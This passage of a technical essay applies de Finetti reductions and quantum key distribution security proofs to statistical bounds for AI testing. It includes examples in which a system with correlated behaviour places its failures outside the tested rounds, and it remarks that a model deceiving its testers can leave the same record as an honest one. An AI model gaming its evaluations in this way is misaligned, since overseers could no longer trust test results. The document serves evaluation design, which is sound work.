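Renner instead relaxes the requirement of independence. His theorem sets aside a small part of the pool and shows that the rest behaves like a mixture of sequences in which most rounds are independent and identically distributed but a limited number can be arbitrary. For a million pass/fail rounds, with 10,000 set aside and another 10,000 allowed to be arbitrary, his formula gives an error far below one in a million. The theorem works well for quantities that barely change when a few rounds do, such as the energy of a large physical system. It is much less useful for a claim about rare failures, because the 10,000 arbitrary rounds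 are about 1% of the total and could all be failures.

For a simple count of failures, the hypergeometric calculation avoids these problems because it has no error term, but it still requires many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a pool of 10 million records contains at most ten failures, an auditor would have to score about 2.4 million records and find no failures.

### Exchangeability by judgement and by shuffling

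Testers can't establish independence by looking at a sample. Renner gives the example of a sequence of $N$ results drawn at random from all those with an even number of failures. Any $N-1$ of the results look exactly like independent tosses of a fair coin, yet together they determine the last one. A test that leaves out even one result therefore can't distinguish this sequence from an independent one.

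Exchangeability is easier to achieve, but people do so in two very different ways. One is to judge that it holds. A tester who treats next month's prompts as exchangeable with last month's is judging that the dates carry no relevant information. This can be reasonable, and statisticians who regard probability as a degree of belief have long used de Finetti's theorem to support such reasoning. But it is a belief about the world, and a new kind of user or a popular new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) could make it false.

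The other way is to shuffle the cases. A random permutation makes any finite list of cases exchangeable, whatever they contain and however they depend on one another. Vovk notes that this is easy in practice, although the shuffled list may be very far from i.i.d. Shuffling is a much better foundation for a claim about an adversary, because it relies on the tester's own random numbers rather than on a guess about the adversary.

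But shuffling makes cases exchangeable only if they were in the pool. Shuffling a benchmark, for example, doesn't make its prompts exchangeable with the ones users will send. To learn how a system behaves in use, developers should first collect prompts from users and then pick a random subset for testing. Even then, next month's prompts weren't in the pool, so applying the result to them takes judgement.

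A live test with shuffled prompts needs the further assumption that the system doesn't remember earlier rounds or change between them. A random order doesn't help if the system's answers depend on where each prompt falls in the test. An audit of finished records doesn't need this assumption, because the results are already fixed when the auditor picks among them.

### How the symmetry fails in AI tests

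Tested and untested cases most often fail to be interchangeable because test prompts and real prompts come from different sources. Testers can't detect this from the test results alone, so they need at least a small sample from real use. They can then pool both sets, randomly relabel the cases as "test" or "real" many times, and count how often the random labels produce a gap in failure rates at least as large as the original labels did.

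The guard model Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91% on 1,300 public prompts and 34% on 145 new ones. If the two sets had been exchangeable, randomly relabelling prompts as public or new would typically have produced a gap of about three percentage points. The actual gap of 57 points is about 18 times as large. This rules out treating the public prompts as a random sample of a pool that includes the new ones, although it doesn't explain why the scores differ.

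When a model fails on almost no test prompts and almost no real ones, testers learn very little by comparing its failure rates. They can instead compare the prompts by training a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones and trying it on prompts it hasn't seen. If the classifier does better than guessing, the two sources of prompts differ. The model might still fail equally often on both, but testers would need to show that separately.

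A test can also go wrong when the pool is right but the testers take cases in their stored order. MMLU, the 57-subject benchmark, has about 246 questions per subject. If testers sort them by subject and run only the first 1,000, they cover about four subjects. Because a model's scores vary so much between subjects, the result could be far above or below its score on the whole benchmark.

If the order of the questions matters, failures cluster. If 20 failures fall at random among 1,000 rounds, the expected number of neighbouring pairs that both fail is 0.38, so eight such pairs would be strong evidence that the order matters. If the questions come with subject labels, testers can use a check from Lin and colleagues, who split each subject's questions into random halves 500 times and correlated the subject scores from the two halves. A high correlation means that some subjects are consistently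 harder than others for the model, so a block of neighbouring questions isn't a fair sample. They caution that such checks are not formal tests of exchangeability. Testers ask each question only once in a single run, so they can't measure the correlation between two particular questions. Here they can easily fix the ordering problem by drawing the 1,000 questions at random from the whole file.

Developers sometimes update the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's text) or the scorer while a test is running. The rounds before and after the update then come from different systems, and shuffling the prompts beforehand doesn't make them exchangeable. Any change in the failure rate appears as a jump at the update. Suppose an update came after round 500 of 1,000, and all 12 failures came later. If the results were exchangeable, the chance of this would be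 about 1 in 4,400. If nobody knows when the update happened, testers can look for the split with the largest difference in failure rates. Because almost any record has some split that looks suspicious, they must compare that difference with the largest difference in shuffled copies of the same results.

A test without failures can't reveal an update in this way, because the observed failure rate is zero on both sides of any split. Testers have to rely on version numbers and timestamps instead. If these show an update after round 500, only the last 500 rounds tested the current version, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

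## Extending a bound from independent behaviour to correlated behaviour

Diaconis and Freedman's bounds add an error to the probability of every event, and for a rare event that error makes up nearly all of the bound. A de Finetti reduction instead bounds the probability of any sequence of results under an exchangeable (permutation-invariant) behaviour by a certain factor times its probability under a fixed i.i.d. mixture. Dropping the independence assumption loosens the bound by this factor, called the prefactor.

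The urn with one red and one black ball is the smallest example. No i.i.d. mixture reproduces its two draws. But suppose someone tosses a coin with a red side and a black side twice, after picking its bias uniformly between 0 and 1. The tosses come up red-red or black-black with probability 1/3 each, and red-black or black-red with probability 1/6 each. The urn gives red-black and black-red with probability 1/2 each, so no event is more than three times as likely under the urn as under the coin.

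### The proof for rounds without inputs

Suppose that each of $n$ rounds has one of $l$ possible outcomes, and let $t_1,\dots,t_l$ be the number of times each outcome occurs. Bardet, Lancien and Nechita (2018), in *de Finetti reductions for partially exchangeable probability distributions*, start from the fact that reordering can turn a sequence into any other sequence with the same counts, and into no others. A permutation-invariant behaviour $P$ must therefore give all sequences with the same counts the same probability. There are $n!/(t_1!\cdots t_l!)$ such sequences and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so each sequence $x$ satisfies

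$$P(x) \le \frac{t_1!\cdots t_l!}{n!}.$$

For the mixture $\tau$, draw one single-round behaviour $q = (q_1,\dots,q_l)$ uniformly at random from all possible ones. The probability of $x$ is the average of $q_1^{t_1}\cdots q_l^{t_l}$ over all $q$, which is a standard integral:

$$\tau(x) = (l-1)!\int q_1^{t_1}\cdots q_l^{t_l}\,dq = \frac{t_1!\cdots t_l!}{n!}\cdot\binom{n+l-1}{l-1}^{-1}.$$

The last factor is the same for all counts. Since there are exactly $\binom{n+l-1}{l-1}$ possible sets of counts, the mixture makes every set of counts equally likely. Combining the two formulas gives

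$$P(x) \;\le\; \binom{n+l-1}{l-1}\,\tau(x) \;\le\; (n+1)^{l-1}\,\tau(x).$$

The second inequality holds because the binomial coefficient is the product of $(n+j)/j$ for $j = 1,\dots,l-1$, and none of these terms exceeds $n+1$.

With only passes and failures, $l = 2$ and the prefactor is $n+1$, which is 3 for the urn and 2,001 for 2,000 rounds. If a scorer uses three grades, such as harmless, borderline and harmful, the prefactor for 2,000 rounds is about 2 million, and the simpler formula gives 4 million.

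To bound the probability of an event $E$, add up the inequality over all the sequences in $E$. Since $\tau$ is an i.i.d. mixture, any bound that holds for every i.i.d. behaviour also holds for $\tau(E)$. Therefore

$$P(E) \;\le\; (n+1)^{l-1}\,\tau(E) \;\le\; (n+1)^{l-1}\,\max_q\, q^{\otimes n}(E),$$

where $q^{\otimes n}$ means $n$ independent rounds of $q$. This is the extension from independent to correlated behaviour.

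The prefactor depends heavily on the choice of mixture. Arnon-Friedman gives the example of comparing $P$ with independent, equally likely outcomes. A system that fails in every round produces the all-failures sequence with probability 1, while a fair coin produces it with probability $2^{-n}$. The prefactor would then be $2^n$, or about $10^{602}$ for 2,000 rounds.

### Systems that receive inputs

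Arnon-Friedman and Renner (2013), in *de Finetti reductions for correlations*, treat systems with $m$ possible inputs and $l$ possible outputs in each round. They describe a system by $P(a|x)$, the probability of the list of outputs $a$ given the list of inputs $x$. The system is permutation-invariant if reordering the inputs and outputs together leaves these probabilities unchanged. There is then one i.i.d. mixture $\tau$ that works for every such system:

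$$P(a|x) \le (n+1)^{m(l-1)}\,\tau(a|x) \qquad\text{for all } a \text{ and } x.$$

The proof applies the earlier counting argument to each input separately, which works because swapping two rounds with the same input leaves the list of inputs unchanged. The $n_j$ rounds that received input $j$ contribute a factor of at most $(n_j+1)^{l-1}$, and the overall factor is the product of these. If a pass/fail system receives each of two inputs 1,000 times, the product is $1{,}001^2$, or about 1 million, while the general formula gives about 4 million. The proof allows the output in one round to depend in any way on the inputs in other rounds.

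Arnon-Friedman and Renner then apply the inequality to tests. A test in their sense picks a list of inputs from a fixed distribution, collects the outputs and ends in one of two ways. They call the bad ending "fail", which here would be easy to confuse with a failure of the model, so call it the bad event $B$. If the probability of $B$ doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, then

$$\Pr_P[B] \le (n+1)^{m(l-1)}\,\Pr_\tau[B]$$

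for every system $P$, whether or not it is permutation-invariant. This works because shuffling the rounds of any system at random produces a permutation-invariant one, and a test that ignores order gives the same probability of $B$ before and after the shuffle.

The bound requires symmetry in either the test or the behaviour. The inequality holds for any behaviour if the test ignores order, and for any event if the behaviour is exchangeable, including events that depend on order, such as ten failures in a row.

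Arnon-Friedman and Renner also give a more intuitive form of the result, in which the mixture behaves exactly like $P$ with probability one over the prefactor and like something else the rest of the time. For instance, the coin of unknown bias behaves like the urn a third of the time, like an urn with two red balls a third of the time, and like an urn with two black balls the remaining third. An event that almost never happens with the coin can't be common with the urn, because the urn makes up a third of the coin's behaviour.

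### Why a multiplied error suits rare events

The additive bound was 0.2% for the developer with a one-in-a-million bound on damage in 1,000 independent rounds. The reduction multiplies one in a million by 1,001 and gives 0.1%, which is hardly better.

With the reduction, a stronger proof for independent rounds now gives a stronger bound for correlated ones. If the developer gets the independent bound down to one in a billion, the reduction gives a correlated bound of one in a million. The reduction also applies to the run itself, which doesn't have to be part of a longer exchangeable sequence. Bardet and colleagues point out that Diaconis and Freedman's bound is trivial when applied to the whole sequence.

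Bounds for independent rounds often shrink exponentially as $n$ grows, while the prefactor grows only as a power of $n$. Suppose that a bad event in a pass/fail test has probability at most $e^{-n/200}$ under every i.i.d. behaviour. With 2,000 rounds, this bound is 0.0045%, and the reduction raises it to 9%. With 4,000 rounds, the bound is 2 in a billion, and the reduction raises it to 8 in a million. Doubling the number of rounds squares the exponential term but only roughly doubles the prefactor.

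The reduction gives no useful bound at the confidence levels that most test reports use. If an event has a 5% chance under independence, multiplying by the prefactor of 1,001 for 1,000 rounds gives a bound of about 50, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The extended bound is useful only if the independent bound is well below one over the prefactor. To get a 5% error rate after the extension, a developer would need to start from about 0.005%.

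### An example with 2,000 rounds

Suppose a system runs for 2,000 pass/fail rounds and testers score a random half of them. The bad event is that the tested half contains no failures and the untested half contains at least 20, a failure rate of 2% or more.

If the system fails independently with probability $p$ in each round, the bad event has probability

$$(1-p)^{1000}\;\Pr[\mathrm{Bin}(1000,p)\ge 20],$$

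where $\mathrm{Bin}(1000,p)$ is the number of failures in 1,000 independent rounds. A low $p$ makes 20 failures unlikely and a high $p$ makes a clean test unlikely. The best compromise is a failure rate of about 1.04%. The tested half is then clean with probability $2.9\times10^{-5}$ and the other half has 20 or more failures with probability 0.5%, so the bad event has probability $1.44\times10^{-7}$.

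A system with correlated rounds can do better by fixing its total number of failures in advance. If there are $F$ failures among the 2,000 rounds, all of them have to land in the untested half, which happens with probability

$$\prod_{i=0}^{F-1}\frac{1000-i}{2000-i}.$$

Each extra failure roughly halves this probability, so the system does best by producing exactly 20 failures, the smallest number that counts. The probability is then $8.66\times10^{-7}$. This is the exact worst case, because every exchangeable behaviour is a mixture of behaviours with a fixed number of failures.

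The exact worst case is six times the highest i.i.d. value because the total number of failures from an independent source varies randomly. At $p = 1.04\%$, the source produces exactly 20 failures only 9% of the time. The bad event can't happen with fewer than 20 failures, and it becomes less likely with more than 20.

The reduction multiplies the best i.i.d. value by 2,001 to give an upper bound of $2.89\times10^{-4}$, which is 333 times the exact worst case. The table includes two intermediate bounds that help show where the bound becomes loose.

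| Quantity | Probability of the bad event | Multiple of the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Best i.i.d. behaviour | 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.17 |
| Exact worst case for exchangeable rounds | 8.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 2,001 × uniform mixture | 1.71 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 66 × best i.i.d. behaviour | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| 2,001 × best i.i.d. behaviour | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 333 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from replacing the average over $p$ with the maximum. In the uniform mixture, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and most of them make a clean test practically impossible. The mixture therefore produces the bad event with probability $8.6\times10^{-10}$, which is 168 times lower than the best single value of $p$. Multiplying the mixture's probability by 2,001 gives a bound only twice the exact worst case. The remaining factor of two comes from adding up the worst cases for 20 failures, 21, 22 and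 so on, each about half the one before.

An analyst who can calculate the mixture's probability should use it, but often only a bound that holds for each i.i.d. behaviour is available. Bardet and colleagues handle this case by comparing each set of counts with the i.i.d. behaviour that has the same proportions (for 20 failures in 2,000 rounds, a failure rate of 1%), instead of comparing all of them with one fixed mixture. The factor then grows only as $n^{(l-1)/2}$, and their formula gives about 66 for 2,000 pass/fail rounds. The comparison now depends on the behaviour in question, but that doesn't matter if the independent bound covers every i.i.d. behaviour.

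A factor of 333 in probability also matters less than it seems to, at least for this test. If testers find no failures in one half, the exact calculation lets them rule out five or more failures in the other half at 95% confidence. With the reduction, they can rule out only 13 or more at the same confidence. Each extra failure halves the probability, so the factor of 333 raises the threshold by about eight failures.

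The reduction is unnecessary for an event this simple, since the exact count is easier and better. The reduction is useful when the event depends on many kinds of outcome in a complicated way, and there is a proof for independent rounds but no known way to do an exact count.

### What to check before using it

The reduction depends on the symmetry of the test. If the testers in the example scored the first 1,000 rounds instead of a random half, a system that passes 1,000 rounds and then always fails would produce the bad event every time. The best i.i.d. value would still be $1.44\times10^{-7}$, because order makes no difference to independent rounds, so the reduction would give a badly wrong answer. If the testers choose the half at random, the same system's 1,000 failures are spread over both halves, and it has essentially no chance of a clean test.

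Some problems are already symmetric, so they need no shuffling. *Non-signalling parallel repetition using de Finetti reductions* (2014) studies cooperating players who receive the questions for many copies of a game at once. The rules treat the copies alike, so the paper can assume without loss of generality that the players' strategy does too. Reordering the copies moves each copy's questions and answers together, and the players keep their roles.

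The bad event must also be defined by the complete record of inputs and outputs, including the untested rounds. "At least 20 failures in the untested half" qualifies, but "the model is trying to deceive its testers" doesn't, because an honest model and a deceptive one could leave the same record. Arnon-Friedman describes a similar difficulty in cryptography. A key's secrecy depends on the process that produced it and can't be determined from the key alone, so security proofs use another form of the reduction, which bounds how well anyone could tell the real protocol from an ideal one.

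The reduction bounds the chance that a test comes out clean *and* the untested half is bad, but not the chance that the untested half is bad *given* a clean test. A system that always places 20 failures at random among 2,000 rounds gets a clean test only about once in 1.15 million runs, but whenever it does, all 20 failures are in the untested half. Testers can therefore say that their procedure would rarely give a misleading clean result, but to judge how likely it is that a particular clean result is misleading, they also need some idea of how common such systems are.

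The condition most likely to cause trouble with AI systems is that the independent bound must hold for every possible single-round behaviour, because the mixture contains all of them and gives no special weight to the one the testers observed.

Even knowing the average failure rate isn't enough. Suppose a developer has established that the system fails in at most 0.3% of rounds on average, and so works out the independent bound only for rates up to 0.3%. In the example this bound is $3.6\times10^{-12}$, and multiplying by 2,001 gives a limit of $7\times10^{-9}$. But a system could place exactly 20 failures at random among the 2,000 rounds in 30% of runs, and never fail in the other runs. Its average failure rate is 0.3%, yet it produces the bad event with probability $2.6\times10^{-7}$, which is 36 times the supposed limit. This happens because the failures are concentrated in runs with a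 failure rate of 1%, and the developer's bound covers only rates up to 0.3%.

The mixture contains behaviours that the real system can't have. In Arnon-Friedman's games the players can't communicate, yet the mixture includes behaviours in which one player's answer depends on the other player's question. A bound for players who can't communicate is therefore not enough by itself. Arnon-Friedman shows that these behaviours can't always be left out of the mixture. If they could be, with a prefactor that is a power of $n$, the chance of winning all $n$ games would be at most that prefactor times $\omega^n$, where $\omega$ is the best chance of winning one game. For some games the chance falls more slowly than that.

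For games whose questions are drawn independently in each round, she gets around this by showing, with a separate argument, that the data from players who can't communicate look as if they came from an i.i.d. behaviour with almost no communication. A developer would need a similar argument if their proof for independent rounds relies on a structural fact about the model, such as that two copies of it can't exchange messages.

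### How symmetry changes the price

The exponent $m(l-1)$ is the number of free parameters in a description of one round. Each of the $m$ inputs has $l$ output probabilities, which must add up to 1, so $l-1$ of them are free. When the inputs and outputs are arbitrary text, the exponent is enormous. But if the system has further symmetries, fewer parameters are free. Arnon-Friedman and Renner prove that the prefactor then falls to $(n+1)^d$, where $d$ is the number of free parameters that remain.

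Suppose a model receives requests in ten languages and each answer passes or fails. There are ten free numbers, one failure rate per language, and the prefactor for 2,000 rounds is about $10^{33}$. If the language makes no difference to the chance of any pattern of failures, only one free number remains and the prefactor is 2,001. The independent bound also becomes easier to prove, because it has to cover only behaviours that treat all ten languages alike. But if the model is weaker in one language, the smaller prefactor doesn't apply, and a test without failures wouldn't reveal that the symmetry was wrongly assumed.

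Arnon-Friedman and Renner developed this for the CHSH game, the Bell game behind most device-independent protocols when they wrote. Two players each receive a bit as a question and answer with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and agree otherwise. There are four pairs of questions and four pairs of answers, so the general exponent is 4 × 3 = 12, and the prefactor for 2,000 rounds is about $4\times10^{39}$. They assume a symmetry under which all winning answers are equally likely, all losing answers are equally likely, and the chance of losing doesn't depend on the questions. The chance of losing is then the only free number, so the prefactor is again 2,001. In this case the mixture also contains no behaviours that require communication, which removes the difficulty with forbidden behaviours.

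Bardet and colleagues also consider sequences with less symmetry, whose probability depends on the first outcome and on how often each pair of outcomes occurs in consecutive rounds. A failure may then be more likely just after another failure. They compare these sequences with Markov chains, in which each round depends only on the one before. For 2,000 pass/fail rounds, their factor rises from 66 to about 2.2 billion, and the analyst has to prove the original bound for every Markov chain instead of every i.i.d. behaviour.

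## Quantum key distribution, where the extension is proved and used

Two people, conventionally called Alice and Bob, want to share a string of random bits that nobody else knows, so they can encrypt messages with it. They have a quantum channel, such as an optical fibre, which an eavesdropper called Eve may control completely. They also have an ordinary channel, where Eve can read every message but not alter any.

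In BB84, which Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice sends Bob single photons. For each photon, she picks a random bit and one of two bases, which are ways of encoding the bit in the photon's polarisation. Bob measures each photon in a random basis. He gets Alice's bit if their bases match and a random result if they don't. Afterwards they announce their bases but not their bits, and discard the rounds in which the bases differ.

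Eve doesn't know the basis while a photon is in transit. If she measures every photon in a guessed basis and sends on a replacement, she guesses wrong half the time, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time. Errors therefore appear in 25% of the rounds that Alice and Bob keep. They compare a random sample of their bits and abort if they find too many errors. Otherwise they correct the remaining errors and perform privacy amplification, using a random function to compress the string into a key so short that Eve knows almost nothing about the key, despite her partial knowledge of the longer string.

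### What the eavesdropper may do

Security proofs let Eve do anything to the photons that physics permits, with perfect equipment and unlimited memory. A collective attack restricts only her interaction with the photons, which must be independent and identical for each one. She makes each photon interact with a fresh probe (a small quantum system of her own) and stores the probes. She may choose the most damaging interaction, and she may measure all the probes together after listening to the public discussion.

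In a general attack, Eve may use a single large probe that interacts with all the photons, so her treatment of photon 500 can depend on the 499 before it. Much simpler attacks also fall outside the definition of a collective attack. *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (Tupkary, 2026) gives the example of an Eve who treats odd and even rounds differently. Nothing stops her from doing this, so Alice and Bob need security against general attacks.

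The proofs usually replace the photons with $n$ pairs of particles that Eve supplies, giving one particle of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob. A density matrix, the quantum counterpart of a probability distribution, describes the state of the pairs. After a collective attack, the state is $\sigma^{\otimes n}$, which is $n$ independent copies of a single-pair state $\sigma$. After a general attack, it can be any joint state of the $n$ pairs.

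Renner gave the first general reduction from one kind of attack to the other, using the theorem described earlier that sets aside some rounds and treats the rest as nearly independent. Physicists call it the exponential de Finetti theorem because its error falls exponentially with the number of rounds set aside. In *Finite-key security against coherent attacks in quantum key distribution*, Sheridan, Le and Scarani (2010) calculated how much key this reduction would leave Alice and Bob after a run of realistic length, and found that in practice they would get none. They explain that the theorem compares the states that the two kinds of attack produce, a much finer comparison than security requires.

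### The postselection theorem

*Post-selection technique for quantum channels with applications to quantum cryptography* (Christandl, König and Renner, 2008) compares protocols instead of states. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the real protocol and $\mathcal{F}$ an ideal protocol that runs $\mathcal{E}$ and then replaces its output with a perfect key of the same length. The real protocol is $\varepsilon$-secure if, whatever Eve does, Alice's and Bob's keys are identical, uniformly random and independent of everything she knows, except with probability $\varepsilon$. An abort produces a key of length zero, which counts as secure.

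To measure the difference, imagine a player who receives either $\mathcal{E}$ or $\mathcal{F}$ with equal probability, runs it once on any input and guesses which it was. The best possible chance of guessing correctly is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\|\mathcal{E}-\mathcal{F}\|_\diamond ,$$

where the last term, the diamond norm, is 0 for identical protocols and 2 for protocols that the player can always tell apart. Security means keeping this norm below $\varepsilon$. Computing it directly would require a search over all joint states of $n$ pairs.

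The theorem replaces that search with a single input, the de Finetti state

$$\tau = \int \sigma^{\otimes n}\, d\mu(\sigma),$$

which is an i.i.d. mixture over all single-pair states. Write $\Delta = \mathcal{E}-\mathcal{F}$, and let $d$ be the dimension of one pair. The symmetry condition is that for every reordering $\pi$ of the pairs there is an operation $K_\pi$ on the output that undoes its effect, so that $K_\pi \circ \Delta \circ \pi = \Delta$. Then

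$$\|\Delta\|_\diamond \;\le\; g\,\big\|(\Delta\otimes \mathrm{id})(\tau_R)\big\|_1, \qquad g = \binom{n+d^2-1}{n} \le (n+1)^{d^2-1}.$$

Here $\tau_R$ is the de Finetti state together with an extra system $R$ that contains everything correlated with that state, and Eve has $R$. The norm on the right measures how well someone with both the output and $R$ could tell the two protocols apart.

The factor $g$ has the same form as the prefactor for rounds without inputs, except that the exponent is now $d^2-1$, the number of free parameters in a density matrix of dimension $d$.

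### How the proof works

Suppose Eve supplies some joint state $\rho$ of the $n$ pairs. The proof begins by shuffling the pairs at random and giving Eve a record of the shuffle. By the symmetry condition, this doesn't change how far the real protocol is from the ideal one. The average over all shuffles,

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi \pi(\rho),$$

doesn't change when the pairs are reordered, so the proof has to consider only states with this property.

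The next step accounts for everything Eve could know. A state is pure if nothing outside the system can be correlated with it. If each pair is given a partner system of the same dimension $d$, some pure state of all the pairs and partners, called a purification of $\bar\rho$, agrees with $\bar\rho$ on the pairs and stays the same when the pairs are reordered along with their partners. If Eve holds the partners, she has all the information about the pairs that anyone outside them could have.

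Pure states with this symmetry lie in the symmetric subspace. Since a pair and its partner together have dimension $d^2$, this subspace has dimension $g$. For a million pairs of qubits (two-level quantum systems such as a photon's polarisation), $d = 4$ and $g$ is about $10^{78}$. Without the symmetry, the space would have dimension $16^{1{,}000{,}000}$, a number with more than a million digits.

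The last step produces any state in this subspace from a single fixed one. Pick a basis $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_g$ of the subspace that includes the state of interest, add another system $N$ of the same dimension, and form

$$|\Psi\rangle = \frac{1}{\sqrt g}\sum_{i=1}^{g} |\nu_i\rangle\otimes|\nu_i\rangle_N .$$

Measuring $N$ in this basis gives outcome $i$ with probability $1/g$ and leaves the pairs and partners in state $\nu_i$. Ignoring $N$ leaves them in an equal mixture of all the $\nu_i$, which is the same as an average over independent, identical copies of a random pure state. On the pairs alone, this average is the de Finetti state $\tau$.

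So Eve could have obtained any state she wanted, with probability $1/g$, by starting from $\Psi$ and measuring $N$. If the real protocol differed from the ideal one by some amount on her state, it would differ by at least $1/g$ of that amount on $\Psi$. The difference on her state is therefore at most $g$ times the difference on $\Psi$, which is the theorem. The urn with two balls followed the same pattern, since its behaviour made up a third of the behaviour of a coin of unknown bias.

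In physics, "postselection" means keeping only the cases in which a measurement gave a chosen outcome, and *Assumptions in Quantum Cryptography* (2015) traces the technique's name to this step. But Tupkary admits in a footnote to being unsure why it is called that, because Alice and Bob never postselect any of their data.

A bound on collective attacks covers every $\sigma^{\otimes n}$ with Eve holding the partners, and therefore their average. It can't yet be applied to $\Psi$, because there Eve also holds $N$, which gives her extra information, for instance about which $\sigma$ occurred. Christandl and colleagues compensate by shortening the key by twice the number of qubits in $N$, a reduction of at most $2(d^2-1)\log_2(n+1)$ bits.

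### What the extension costs

For a million pairs of qubits, $d^2-1$ is 15 and the simple formula gives a factor of

$$(10^6+1)^{15} \approx 10^{90}.$$

The exact binomial coefficient is smaller by a factor of about $15!$, which is how it comes to $10^{78}$. With the simple formula, a security level of $10^{-10}$ against general attacks requires about $10^{-100}$ against collective ones. The key also loses $30\log_2(10^6+1)$, or about 600 bits. (Sheridan and colleagues write the exponent as $d^4-1$ because their $d$ is the dimension of one particle. For qubits this is also 15.)

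No experiment could check a probability of $10^{-100}$ by counting failures. It comes from a proof, in which the error against collective attacks falls exponentially with $n$. According to Christandl and colleagues, Alice and Bob can bring this error down to $2^{-c\delta^2 n}$, for some constant $c$, by giving up a fraction $\delta$ of the key. Against general attacks the bound becomes

$$\varepsilon \le 2^{-c\delta^2 n + (d^2-1)\log_2(n+1)} .$$

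For $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ against collective attacks alone, $c\delta^2 n$ must be about 33. The extension adds 299, bringing it to 332, so with the same number of rounds Alice and Bob must give up a fraction about 3.2 times as large.

The effect is easiest to see in the sampling error. If Alice and Bob estimate an error rate from $m$ test rounds, Sheridan and colleagues add a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)+2\ln(m+1)}{2m}} .$$

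With 100,000 test rounds, the margin is 1.5 percentage points for $\varepsilon = 10^{-10}$ and 3.6 points for $10^{-100}$. If the observed error rate is 2%, the standard formula for BB84 gives about 0.64 secret bits per raw bit with the smaller margin and 0.55 with the larger, before other deductions for finite length. Lowering the failure probability by 90 orders of magnitude therefore shortens the key by about a seventh in this calculation.

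### What later work corrected

The 2008 argument had a gap in the step that compensates for Eve's extra system $N$. Nahar, Tupkary and colleagues (2024) report in *Postselection technique for optical Quantum Key Distribution with improved de Finetti reductions* that an earlier attempt to close the gap also contained an error. They repair the argument by reasoning backwards from the key. If a key of $\ell$ bits is nearly secret, the string it came from must have contained about $\ell$ bits that Eve couldn't predict. Giving her $N$ reduces that number by at most $2\log_2 g$, and compressing the string to a correspondingly shorter key restores secrecy.

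Going backwards and forwards in this way introduces a square root. If the protocol has error $\varepsilon$ against collective attacks, the error against general attacks is at most

$$g\left(\sqrt{8\varepsilon}+\tilde\varepsilon\right)$$

instead of $g\varepsilon$. Alice and Bob choose $\tilde\varepsilon$ themselves, at the price of a further $2\log_2(1/2\tilde\varepsilon)$ bits of key. The table compares the two versions for a million qubit pairs and a target of $10^{-10}$, with half of the allowed error assigned to $\tilde\varepsilon$.

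| | 2008 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Error needed against collective attacks, simple factor $10^{90}$ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰² |
| Bits removed from the key, simple factor | 598 | 1,262 |
| Error needed against collective attacks, exact factor | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| Bits removed from the key, exact factor | 517 | 1,101 |

The exponential decay offsets this too. With the simple factor, $c\delta^2 n$ has to be about 670 instead of 332, so the sampling margin in the example grows from 3.6 to 4.9 percentage points and the secret bits per raw bit fall from 0.55 to 0.49. Longer runs reduce the loss. With 100 million pairs, $c\delta^2 n$ has to be only about 870, so the fraction that Alice and Bob give up is about a ninth of what it was with a million.

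Another correction concerns Alice's source. The 2008 proof assumes that Eve supplies both halves of every pair, but in most real systems Alice prepares photons and sends them. Christandl and colleagues wrote in an endnote that their result extends immediately to such protocols. One can describe Alice as keeping half of a pair and sending the other half. But Eve never touches the half that Alice keeps, so its state is known in advance, and the original mixture also includes pairs in which that half is in some other state. A proof that has to cover those impossible pairs typically yields no key. Nahar and colleagues solved this with a mixture that contains only pairs with the correct state on Alice's side. Arnon-Friedman's games posed the same difficulty, because the mixture there included players who communicate, but Nahar and colleagues were able to leave the impossible cases out.

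An earlier reduction of this kind had an exponent of 63 for qubit pairs, and the new one returns it to 15. The structure of the detectors can also lower the exponent. A photon may get lost on the way, so Bob's system needs a third dimension for "no photon". His measurement separates this case from the other two, so the proof can count $1^2+2^2 = 5$ parameters for him instead of $3^2 = 9$. For BB84 with single photons, this lowers the exponent from 35 to 19.

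Practical systems use weak laser pulses, which sometimes contain several photons, and Alice varies their brightness to detect Eve exploiting this. For such a protocol with three brightness levels, Tupkary's formula gives an exponent of 3,599 even after these savings. With a million rounds, $g$ would have more than 10,000 digits. The theorem still holds, but only much longer runs can offset a $g$ this large.

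Tupkary also corrects the order of operations in the symmetry condition and disputes the 2008 paper's remark that protocols are typically symmetric already. Alice and Bob usually have to carry out the shuffle. They can do this by shuffling their recorded data, provided they make the same measurements in every round.

### How it compares with other proofs

*Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (2026) presents the postselection technique as one of three ways to handle general attacks in runs of finite length. The technique's main advantage is that it works with any proof of security against collective attacks, whatever method the proof uses.

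How well the postselection technique performs depends on the protocol and on the methods it is compared with. For BB84, Sheridan and colleagues found that it gave nearly as much key as the best possible bound, although they used the 2008 formula without the square root. In 2024 Nahar and colleagues reported that their version outperformed all other known techniques on a protocol that encodes three states in the arrival times of photons. By 2026, Tupkary judged that the technique's key rates were below those of two other approaches. One is a recent form of entropy accumulation, which adds up Eve's uncertainty round by round. The other estimates how many errors Alice and Bob would have seen if they had measured the key rounds in the other basis. *The finite key effect of side-channel-secure quantum key distribution beyond post-selection technique* (2026) applies the second approach to a different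 protocol and needs less than a hundredth of the light pulses that earlier postselection proofs required.

The technique also requires identical rounds, as *Enforcing IID structure on time-bin encoded QKD protocols via coarse-graining* (2026) notes, and not all protocols have them. A detector that goes blind for a moment after each click breaks this requirement, because its response in one round depends on the previous one. Tupkary says it is unclear how to extend the technique to such detectors, and that the technique can't easily handle protocols in which Alice and Bob make announcements while photons are still arriving.

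### Which ingredients an AI evaluation has

**Symmetry** is the easiest ingredient to copy. Alice needs about 20 million random bits to shuffle a million rounds, and she can announce them because Eve has already acted. An auditor who picks at random among finished records can announce the selection for the same reason. But Alice and Bob's test rounds and key rounds come from the same shuffled batch, whereas a model's conversations after release can't be part of the batch its developers shuffled.

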